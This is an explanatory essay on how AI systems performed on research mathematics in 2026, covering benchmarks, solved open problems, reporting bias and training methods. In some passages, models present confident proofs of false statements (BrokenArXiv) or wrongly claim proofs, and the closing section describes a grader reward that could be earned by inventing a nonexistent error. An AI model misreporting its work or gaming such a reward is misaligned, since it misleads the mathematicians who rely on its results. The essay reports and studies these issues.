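In all these tests, as at the IMO, the people setting the problems choose precise questions that are small enough to settle, and they already know the answers. First Proof's problems come from real research, but the mathematicians who posed them had already found out which statements were true, worth proving and provable in a few pages.

This selection also makes comparisons with people misleading, such as the claim in the headline of Castelvecchi's *Nature* article that humans outperformed AI on First Proof's second batch. The organisers accepted only problems that their contributors had solved, so people were bound to score ten out of ten. No single person attempted all ten, and a specialist in one of these fields would probably struggle with most of the others, especially in 24 hours.

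First Proof does give fewer hints than a typical olympiad. Four problems in the second batch didn't indicate whether the statement was true. Problem 7 was about whether a certain geometric object can always shrink to a point. The authors had spent two or three hours trying to prove a related property before they looked for a counterexample and found one at once. All four AI systems found counterexamples, but the Princeton harness tried to prove the wrong answer on two other problems.

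MathArena tests for this kind of mistake separately with BrokenArXiv, which gives a model false statements based on recent papers and checks whether it rejects them. As of May 2026, even leading models often produced supposed proofs of them.

None of the tests measures whether a system can choose a good question. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing it. It is easier to test whether a system can solve problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used 68 open problems and required proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and four other systems solved none.

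## What have AI systems shown by solving open problems?

Solving an open problem is better evidence of research ability than passing a test, because nobody can check in advance that the problem has an answer within reach. AI systems solved a great many open problems in 2026. These results are harder to interpret than test scores, though, because developers usually chose the problems and often didn't report failures.

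### The easy Erdős problems

In January 2026, Daniel Litt said that models at the time were at about "the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. The Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved that month fit his description. One was an old contest problem. Another, number 728, was open but minor, and Liu says it was solved with known methods.

In February, researchers ran a more systematic trial of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it and revises it. They gave it 700 problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website, and specialists judged the output that passed an automatic screening. By Liu's count, Aletheia solved four open problems on its own. The study dealt with 13 problems in all, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate. The 13 include problems whose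 solutions were already in print, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open.

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), many of these problems had stayed open because the literature was scattered or the wording was ambiguous. Gowers (2026) wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that a language model has a good chance of finding an easy argument that people have missed, often because few of them looked.

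Bloom disagreed with people who had concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. On 16 April he published a list of ten that mathematicians had studied hard for decades, including the unit distance problem.

### Gowers's test

Gowers tried something between the two extremes by giving GPT-5.5 Pro some questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson. Papers that introduce a new quantity in combinatorics often raise more questions than their authors have time to answer, so they were a good source of first problems for PhD students.

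The questions are about sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers consists of all sums of two of its members, where a member may be added to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} has five different sums and {0, 1, 3} has six. For a set of k numbers, the sumset can have any size from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown that numbers below 2^k are enough to produce every size in this range, and he asked whether smaller numbers would do. The model took 17 minutes and 5 seconds to find a construction whose largest number grows only like k², the best possible rate. For k = 30, 2^k is about a billion and k² is 900.

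Both constructions use a set whose pairwise sums are all different. Nathanson in effect used the powers of two, and the model replaced them with a more compact set of a well-known kind.

Gowers then asked about sums of h numbers instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had proved a bound that grows exponentially with k for each fixed h. The model first improved this to a bound exponential in k^α for any α above 1/2, which Rajagopal considered a routine modification of his work. When Gowers asked for a further improvement, it found a polynomial bound. Over the two rounds, the mathematics took about 40 minutes and the writing up about 80.

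The polynomial bound needed a new idea. Rajagopal's sets contained the powers 1, m, m² and so on, which grow exponentially. These powers were useful because each is m times the one before, and these relations control how many different sums there are. The model started with a compact set of numbers whose sums almost never coincide, then added m times each number to the set. This gives about half as many relations, but all the numbers stay small. Rajagopal said that the idea was completely original, as far as he could tell, and that he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two.

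Gowers called the result "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He didn't consider it amazing because it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas, though he noted that a student would have needed quite some time just to absorb Rajagopal's paper. Gowers says he contributed no mathematics himself, but he had deliberately chosen a kind of question likely to include some easy ones. He also didn't know how well models would do in fields where people explore related ideas and must work out which observations are interesting.

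### The unit distance disproof

The unit distance problem had already received a lot of attention. Noga Alon writes in the *Remarks* by Alon and colleagues that he believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI was testing a new general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the disproof in one go, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the exposition.

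To refute Erdős's conjecture, the model had to find ever larger arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ above zero.

Its construction generalises Erdős's grid. A grid point can be written as a complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Some primes factorise in this number system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is a step of length 1 on a grid with spacing 1/5, as in the 3-4-5 triangle. The prime 13 gives another such step, and combining the two gives more. Each new prime multiplies the number of unit steps but also requires a finer grid with more points. These effects nearly cancel, so Erdős's grid has only slightly more than n unit distances.

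The model used a sequence of ever larger number systems instead of a single one. In suitable systems, one prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, where f can be as large as you like. Each pair multiplies the number of unit steps, while the spacing stays fixed because the prime is the same. The points form a grid in 2f dimensions, but the steps keep their length of 1 when the grid is projected onto a plane.

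The number of points and the number of unit steps from each point now both grow like f-th powers. As an invented example, suppose there are n = 100^f points, each at distance 1 from 2^f others. Then each point has about n^0.15 such neighbours, however large f is. In most sequences of number systems, the points would spread out too thinly as f grows. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 provides an infinite sequence in which they don't.

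Mathematicians had reasons for not trying this. Will Sawin explains that replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one gives the same bound, so there was no sign that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail.

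People then improved the proof. The model's proof used several primes and had to balance them carefully, but Sawin noticed that one is enough. The shorter proof by Alon and colleagues gives an explicit δ of about 6 × 10^−38. At that value, ignoring constants, the extra factor n^δ reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10^36 digits. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) addresses the size of the exponent, and TensorFeed gives Sawin's improved δ as 0.014. With that δ, the factor reaches 2 at about 3 × 10^21 points.

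Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He thinks the disproof was fairly easy by this measure. The expert would need hints to look for a counterexample, start from Erdős's grid, and try number systems of increasing size, and perhaps a little more help. He guesses that Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances would need a much longer series.

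Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the disproof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble them. The model's advantage here was partly that it could spend effort on an approach that experts thought unlikely to work.

### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an internal model. The company had tried about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. Other manuscripts concern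 subjects such as geometry and number theory, including a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI released about half of the 722 manuscripts unverified, and warned that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues". It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised fourteen others within days.

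Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it covers only the errors that people found in the first days. OSVerify, a checking agent that Liu helped develop, found mistakes in all 11 preprints he lists as test cases. Some of those results may still be correct, because a mistake doesn't always invalidate a proof.

### How many problems did the systems fail to solve?

Reporting bias arises when people publish successes and leave out failures. The October release is unusual because OpenAI said how many problems it had tried, which readers couldn't have worked out from the 722 manuscripts alone. If each family counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%, or under 5% if only half of the families turn out to be correct. These figures are rough because a family may answer several questions or only part of one.

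In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra. It put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without success. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. This is hearsay, but not implausible, given that the released version of Astra scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős.

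A low success rate should lower a mathematician's expectations when giving a model a problem of their own, particularly as we don't know how OpenAI chose its 4,000 problems. Wood adds that the public doesn't see when a model wrongly claims a proof, and that these claims take up more of mathematicians' time than an admission of failure would.

The record of mathematicians' work has the same bias toward successes. Tsimerman's failed attempt at the unit distance problem became public only after the model had succeeded. The main difference between mathematicians and AI, according to Litt, is that a person chooses a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while in the most successful autonomous AI work, systems have attempted whole lists of problems and solved some of them.

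### Eight results compared

The table lists four more results. In July, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. If a polynomial map has a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant, it can be undone near every point, and the conjecture said that it can then be undone everywhere. The counterexample disproves this in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, is still open. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, observes that the counterexample is easy to check by hand but that its origin is much harder to see.

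The August results came with Lean proofs, and some of them mattered a great deal to specialists. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that he spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The last result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in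 November.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Was the answer expected? | Human guidance | Problems attempted | New concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's Erdős solutions (February) | Google DeepMind, from Bloom's site | Varied | None for the four solutions | 700 | None reported |
| Gowers's test (May) | Gowers, from Nathanson's paper | Not known | Prompts, but no mathematics | Three described | One new idea within Rajagopal's framework |
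| Unit distances (May) | OpenAI, from a set of Erdős problems | No | None in finding the proof | Not disclosed | New combination of known tools |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Apparently Alpöge | Contradicted the conjecture | Not stated | Not disclosed | Unclear |
| Ten results (August) | OpenAI | Varied | People helped to write the papers | Not disclosed; rumoured 500 | Two relied on recent ideas |
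| October release | OpenAI | Varied | Mostly one prompt | About 4,000 | Varied; many not yet assessed |
| Unique Games Conjecture (October) | OpenAI | Agreed with the conjecture | Probably one prompt | Part of the 4,000 | Yes, a new construction |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Apparently Alpöge | Agreed with the conjecture | Alpöge worked with Claude | Not disclosed | Not yet clear |

In May, Gowers was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample without deep insight, by trying many things and getting lucky. The Jacobian result could be explained the same way. The results on the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis can't be, because the systems had to prove general statements.

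### Which of the five differences have these results overcome?

AI systems can now solve research problems without any guarantee that a solution is within reach, as a model did with the unit distance problem, where most experts believed the wrong answer. However, people supplied the problems for all the results in the table. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) describes how a public program called AutoMath searches for open problems and decides which to attempt, but it still chooses from problems that people have posed.

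A problem that needs new methods isn't necessarily beyond AI either. The best evidence is what Rajagopal and Moshkovitz say about the proofs in their own fields, but they are only two people, and many of the October results haven't had similar scrutiny. Other results combine known tools, but as Gowers points out, so does quite a lot of good human mathematics.

Published papers leave out failed attempts, but this gap has mattered less than one might have expected. The model that worked on the unit distance problem generated many failed attempts of its own. Arul Shankar, who read its reasoning, found that it ran quickly through a vast array of ideas and became methodical once it reached the crucial one.

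There is less evidence about long projects. The unit distance proof is only a few pages long for a reader who knows graduate-level number theory, and most of the October results came from one prompt. The main exception in the table is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis; its Lean version is reportedly about 17 million lines long.

Of the differences between competition problems and research, these results have overcome sparse reward the least. Lean can confirm a finished formal proof, but it can't show whether a partial result will lead to one. OpenAI could get around this by trying thousands of problems and publishing the successes, but that doesn't help a mathematician who needs the answer to one particular question.

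## Is research a long chain of competition-style problems?

A reader can divide a proof into steps as small as they like, down to single inferences in Lean. This suggests an optimistic view of research, the decomposition thesis: any proof breaks into lemmas no harder than a contest problem, so a good enough contest solver with enough patience can do research.

It is almost trivially true that a research proof can be broken into lemmas small enough to resemble competition problems. That doesn't mean that someone who can solve competition problems can also do research, because nobody has the list of lemmas when they start on a research problem.

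Liu, who lists the five differences between contests and research, comes close to the thesis in his principles for designing harnesses. One is that "compute can buy intelligence" if the harness doesn't waste too much of it. He hopes ten people with an IQ of 140, organised well, can match one person with an IQ of 400. But he also writes that a good mathematician isn't the same as a good problem solver.

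Some mathematicians don't start from a problem. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers quotes a 1984 interview in which the geometer Michael Atiyah was asked how he selected a problem to study. Atiyah replied that he didn't work that way. He moved around "in the mathematical waters", talking to people and following up whatever interested him, until questions emerged.

### The arithmetic of forty lemmas

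Suppose a proof needs 40 lemmas, and a solver gets each one right 95% of the time. If one wrong lemma ruins the proof, the chance of success is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

If the solver has a perfect checker and three tries at each lemma, the chance of failing all three is 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. The whole proof then succeeds more than 99% of the time.

A less reliable checker changes the result a lot. Suppose it accepts every correct proof but also one wrong proof in five, and the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts something. Each try has a 95% chance of producing a correct proof, which the checker accepts, and a 1% chance of producing a wrong proof that the checker also accepts. An accepted proof is therefore correct with probability 95/96, and the proofs of all 40 lemmas are correct with probability (95/96)^40, or about 66%.

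The same formulas give the chances for a longer proof and for harder lemmas:

| | 40 lemmas, 95% reliability | 400 lemmas, 95% reliability | 40 lemmas, 50% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, no checker | 13% | 1 in 800 million | 1 in a trillion |
| Three tries, perfect checker | 99.5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Tries until accepted, checker passes one wrong proof in five | 66% | 1.5% | 0.07% |

With a perfect checker, the solver can make up for hard lemmas by trying them more times. Ten tries at each of the 50% lemmas would raise the chance of success from 0.5% to 96%. With the unreliable checker, extra tries don't help, because the solver has already stopped at a wrong proof.

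These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because a wrong lemma doesn't always ruin a proof. Klowden and Tao point out in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026) that when a proof has a clear strategy, mathematicians are more likely to be able to repair a local error without abandoning that strategy.

The figures also assume that successes and failures are independent. A solver that always proves 38 of the 40 lemmas and never proves the other two has an average reliability of 95%, but it can't finish the proof however often it tries. Real models behave partly like this. Claude Opus 4.7 made 20 attempts at each Leipzig question, with an average success rate of 15%. If each attempt had had an independent 15% chance of success, the model would have solved about 96% of the questions at least once. It solved only 44%, so its failures were concentrated on particular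 questions.

The most important assumption is that the solver has the right list of lemmas. If a lemma is false, a perfect checker will reject every attempt to prove it, and the solver won't know whether to try again or change the plan. An unreliable checker will eventually accept an invalid proof of it.

### Where the lemmas come from

Suppose a proof has ten stages, with three plausible ways to continue at each, and only one sequence works. A solver who can tell immediately whether each step is right needs at most 30 tries, while one who finds out only at the end may need 59,049. Research usually falls in between, and much of a mathematician's skill lies in recognising a promising step before the proof is complete.

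Gowers's essay helps explain where such steps come from. He divides mathematicians loosely into problem solvers, who want to understand mathematics in order to solve problems, and theory builders, who solve problems in order to understand mathematics. The distinction is about priorities, and Corfield (2007), in a response also called *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, agrees that the labels should be used with care.

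Gowers argues that even in combinatorics, progress depends on general principles that people seldom state as theorems. The thesis that research is a long chain of competition-style problems ought to work best there, because combinatorics is a problem solvers' subject where most papers need little background. As an example, Gowers asks how many subsets of {1, 2, ..., n} you can find such that any two differ in at least n/3 elements. The technique is to choose the subsets at random. Two random subsets differ in about n/2 elements, and the chance that they differ in fewer than n/3 is exponentially small, so you can find exponentially many. He calls the problem very easy if and only if you know the technique.

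Whether a lemma is the size of a contest problem depends on what the solver knows. Theory builders call a theorem deep when it rests on a chain of other significant theorems. Gowers thinks combinatorics has long chains too, but their links are general principles, such as choosing at random. A solver who didn't know these principles would have to rediscover them, and patience alone would not be enough to do that.

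Some problems need a principle that nobody has found yet. Gowers's example is the Ramsey number R(k), the smallest N such that if every pair of N points is joined by a red or blue line, some k of the points must be joined to one another by lines of a single colour. A short argument shows that R(k) is at most 4^k. Gowers spent many months trying to replace the 4 with a smaller number. He thought that a clever argument specific to this problem was very unlikely to work and that a solution would almost certainly introduce a major new technique. Campos, Griffiths, Morris and Sahasrabudhe proved such a bound in 2023, with a new method. Their proof also breaks into small steps, but nobody could have given those steps to a contest solver in 2000, because the method was not yet known.

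Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, went furthest in preparing for a problem before attacking it. He compared a problem to a nut, which he preferred to soak until it opened by itself rather than crack with hammer and chisel. Colin McLarty reports in *The Rising Sea* that Pierre Deligne, Grothendieck's student, described a typical Grothendieck proof as a long series of trivial steps in which "nothing seems to happen", but which ends in a highly non-trivial theorem.

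This example supports the decomposition thesis less than it first appears to. The steps are easier than contest problems because Grothendieck had first found the right definitions, and a solver without those definitions couldn't even state most of the steps.

Grothendieck's method didn't remove the need for problem solving either. According to the blog post *The Generalist* (2014), he treated the Weil conjectures, which concern the solutions of polynomial equations over finite number systems, as a test of his belief that enough generality makes hard problems easy. Deligne proved the last and hardest of them in 1974, mostly with Grothendieck's theory, but he had to attack the problem directly to finish the proof, which disappointed Grothendieck.

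### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

A proof in OpenAI's October release is a good test of the thesis because it concerns a famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have analyzed the proof in detail. The zeta function is the sum of 1/n^s over all positive whole numbers n, extended to complex numbers s for which that sum has no finite value. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the line where s has real part 1/2.

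The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Baiying Liu, 2026) defines it as the claim that, for some fixed number B below 1, no zero has real part greater than B. Earlier theorems had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part of s grows.

OpenAI's model proved the statement with B = 7/8, both for the zeta function and for the related functions that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. This means the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x grows no faster than roughly x^(7/8), compared with roughly x^(1/2) under the full Riemann hypothesis. Even so, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the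 weaker one.

The November proof of the full hypothesis goes further, but people know much less about how its millions of lines of Lean fit together.

The quasi-Riemann argument begins with the Möbius function μ(n). It equals 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If the sum of its values up to D never grows much faster than D^B, the zeta function has no zeros with real part above B. This link is classical, and the hard part is proving that the 1s and −1s cancel well enough to keep the sum that small.

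*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the 372 families in the release, describes the model's method. The model worked in a number system that contains the cube roots of 1 and placed the Möbius sum in a large collection of similar sums. For each number u, it multiplied the terms by sixth roots of 1 that depend on u. When u is the sixth power of a prime, nearly all these factors equal 1, so the collection contains many near-copies of the original sum. If the sums in the collection are small enough on average, the original must be small too.

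To bound that average, the proof uses Poisson summation, a standard way to exchange one sum for another. This produces Gauss sums, which are particular sums of roots of 1. A known identity combines them with the Möbius function and leaves cubic Gauss sums, which are the coefficients of the cubic theta function. The symmetry of that function turns the sixth roots of 1 into plus and minus signs. Earlier work gives strong enough average bounds for families with such signs, but the general bound for sixth roots is too weak.

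The model got from there to 7/8 in two stages. Baiying Liu describes the argument as calculating one average in two ways, which balance at B = 11/12 − ℓ/4. Here ℓ measures the total size of some extra prime factors that the proof introduces. Without them, B is 11/12, and with ℓ = 1/6 it is 7/8. In the second stage, the model assumes that there are zeros beyond 7/8 and derives a contradiction, but one of the estimates relies on the first stage having excluded zeros beyond 11/12. An error in the first stage could therefore invalidate the second, as in the arithmetic of the forty lemmas.

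### Was the hard part in the steps or in the plan?

The proof required no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would, according to Quanta Magazine. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The theory of the cubic theta function dates from 1977, and the other main tools had also already been published. Xie rates the overall design as a new combination that leans towards being new in its own right, and the proof's other devices as incremental. These ratings come from AI readings and limited literature searches, but they agree with Dunn's description.

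Dunn and Radziwiłł had developed some of the proof's tools while working on a different problem. In Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn says seeing them in the proof was "unexpected". This is good evidence that the hard part was planning the proof. The people who knew the tools best could presumably have carried out many of the steps if someone had told them what to combine.

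Later work shows how much easier the problem becomes once someone has a plan. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) gives a shorter proof that uses fourth roots of 1 instead of cube roots, though only for B = 599/600. Ji supplied the idea, and a model wrote the first proof. The proof rests on three propositions about one large sum. One bounds the whole sum, another bounds most of its parts, and the last relates the remaining part to the zeta function. Together they bound the remaining part, and the result about zeros follows. Different people could prove the three propositions separately, but someone first had to choose a sum for which all three are true.

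*A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) extended the result to the zeta functions of all number fields, with B = 1 − 1/6000. The system AxiomProver generated the proofs and verified them in Lean, following the strategy of recent work on another conjecture. The paper appeared six days after OpenAI's release.

Baiying Liu's own results show how little persistence with the same argument can gain. With help from OpenAI's Codex, he adjusted the parameters of the original argument and lowered B from 0.875 to about 0.874957, a gain of about 0.00004. He also proved that this is the best value the same system of estimates can give, though better estimates might lower B further. The proof of the full hypothesis six weeks later used a different approach to bring B down to 1/2.

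The quasi-Riemann proof therefore supports the thesis's optimistic conclusion more than it supports the reasoning behind it. An AI system solved a major research problem without a new theory, but it had to find the plan as well as prove the lemmas. Contests test this kind of planning only on a small scale. We also can't tell from a single success in a large batch of attempts how often a model can find such a plan.

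Some evidence also suggests that the intermediate claims in AI proofs are often poor. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. A good lemma often shortens a formal proof, because the author proves it once and uses it several times. But 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Reuse also shortened OpenAI's proofs by only 31% of the amount possible, compared with 73% in Mathlib.

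Mathlib is a demanding standard because its contributors write lemmas for others to reuse. Some of the useless claims may also come from the translation into Lean rather than from the original argument. Still, lemmas that are enough to prove one theorem can be of little use for the next, which matters more to someone building a theory than to someone who wants a single answer.

### Theory and geometry

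In the 38 families, Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to Grothendieck's motives or Peter Scholze's perfectoid spaces. Xie often found an established method applied in a new setting, as in the quasi-Riemann proof. The lack of a new theory is only weak evidence that models can't build one, because Xie chose the families for their famous problems and OpenAI had asked its model to solve problems rather than develop theories.

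Models can work with deep theory that people have built, and sometimes they build on their own results. One manuscript in the release argues that no algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a rational solution. It relies on two other OpenAI manuscripts, one about a hard part of modern number theory, and has no Lean proof. If each of the three manuscripts had an independent 90% chance of having a correct proof, the chance that all three proofs were correct would be about 73%.

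Geometry may be a harder test because, as Liu notes, some arguments that rely on visual intuition are hard to write down rigorously. He thinks it is unclear whether ability in one area of mathematics transfers to another, for people or for models.

AI systems do have results in geometry. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a 108-page construction of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which answers a question Heinz Hopf asked in 1947. An internal version of Claude produced the manuscript under his direction, and there is now a Lean proof. OpenAI's release also includes a counterexample to the nearby Lagrangian conjecture in symplectic geometry, without a Lean proof. According to Xie, the counterexample extends a research programme that three mathematicians began in 2026.

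Neither result shows how well a model would do on problems where a mathematician sees the answer in a picture long before being able to write it down. Before such an argument can be divided into lemmas, someone must turn the picture into precise statements, which may be the hardest step.

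## Why is research mathematics harder to train on?

Training a model to plan a research proof is hard because the usual training method scores only finished work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The score might be 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. As *PaperSearchQA* (2026) explains, nobody labels the intermediate steps, so a good idea in a failed attempt gets no reward.

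### How a model learns from its own attempts

In a common version of this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same problem and the program gives attempt i a reward r_i. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gives the formula for each attempt's "advantage" over the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / (standard deviation of r)

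Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the model's 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect.

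If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. When one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain any success.

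| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Nearly 100% | 16 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 10,000 |

Extra attempts are useless if the model has no chance of success. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems that a model practically never solves the "dead zone". With ordinary GRPO, the model in that study solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems, even with 16 attempts at each.

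*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared versions of a model saved during training. Versions that failed more problems on every attempt performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. But weaker models fail more often anyway, so this doesn't prove that the lack of useful groups made them perform worse.

### Why contests suit this method

Contest problems are plentiful, and many have a short answer that a program can check. They range from easy school exercises to the IMO, so a developer can nearly always find some that a model solves part of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) recommends concentrating training on problems that the model solves 20% to 80% of the time, where at least 83% of groups of attempts should contain both successes and failures.

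Even contest archives shrink a lot when developers keep only problems with checkable answers. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started with about 20,000 problems from olympiad books and puzzle sites, and kept 4,325 after removing proof questions and those whose answers had no standard form.

Research papers mostly contain proofs, and there are few problems in any one specialty. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to collect 14,056 research problems from papers, workshop notes and websites, which they believe is the largest such collection available for training. A widely used collection of contest-style problems has 860,000. The research problems cover 11,611 narrow topics, an average of about 1.2 per topic, and only 1,171 had known solutions.

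Some research problems come with a score for partial progress. If the task is to fit as many spheres as possible around a central one, a program can count them and reward a small improvement. Ju and Dong observe that systems which improve programs step by step have succeeded mainly on problems like this. Most conjectures have no such score, and there is no obvious way to score the quality of a question.

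### Questions with short answers

One way to address the lack of checkable answers is to rewrite research as questions that have them. For example, a theorem that gives a formula can become a question asking for that formula. *RealMath* (2025) used this method to extract 633 question-and-answer pairs from mathematics papers, but for testing models rather than training them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes turning forum requests for proofs and explanations into short-answer training questions.

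Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on a large scale in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They generated 248,000 problems from standard lists of topics in mathematics and physics, with answers such as equations, sets and matrices, and trained four small models on them by reinforcement learning. Scores rose by 7 to 18 percentage points on a separate test that included RealMath questions, and by 7.5 to 17.5 points on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers. The trained models also beat other models built from the same starting models, so the gain probably didn't come just from doing reinforcement learning of any kind.

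Checking these answers was harder than checking numbers, because the same formula can be written in many ways. In 168 cases, a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer was right, and human reviewers found o3 correct in 94% of them. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore needed a language model to check answers during training.

The larger drawback is that the reward still doesn't depend on the argument, so a model can earn it with a correct answer whose argument is missing a step, like GPT-5.5 Pro's answer on First Proof.

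### Proofs that Lean can check

Lean solves this problem for any statement that its users can express in it, because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, one of the two systems that reached silver-medal level in 2024, is the best-known early example. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes its training loop:

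1. A language model translates about a million ordinary problems into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof of each formal statement.
3. Lean checks what it finds.
4. Training on the verified proofs makes AlphaProof better at finding the next ones, so it can move on to harder problems.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* gives the final number of formal statements as about 80 million, or roughly 80 for each original problem. Many of these translations were presumably inaccurate. Such errors matter less in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a problem to solve, and AlphaProof could learn from disproving a false statement. In research they matter a great deal because, as *From Solvers to Research* stresses, a checked proof doesn't show that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

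*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) moved the method closer to research by adding formalized textbooks, some at graduate level, to public training data. Its developers left out any problem the model had already proved more than three times. They sometimes gave the model only the formal statement, sometimes an informal sketch of the proof, and sometimes a summary of earlier failures. After this training, a single model did significantly better than a more elaborate workflow built on the previous version.

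Lean can also provide feedback before a proof is complete. *From Solvers to Research* describes a method that rewards each valid step and marks the first invalid one. This makes the reward less sparse, but a valid step may not help complete the proof.

### Models that grade written proofs

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, so developers have also trained models to grade such proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They had a model write proofs for 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a contest mathematics website. Experts then scored a sample, giving 1 to complete proofs, 0.5 to sound ones with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to fundamentally flawed ones.

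Shao and colleagues then trained a grader to list a proof's faults and predict the experts' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted and actual scores, so if the experts had given a proof 0.5, the grader could predict 0.5, list an error that didn't exist, and still get the full reward.

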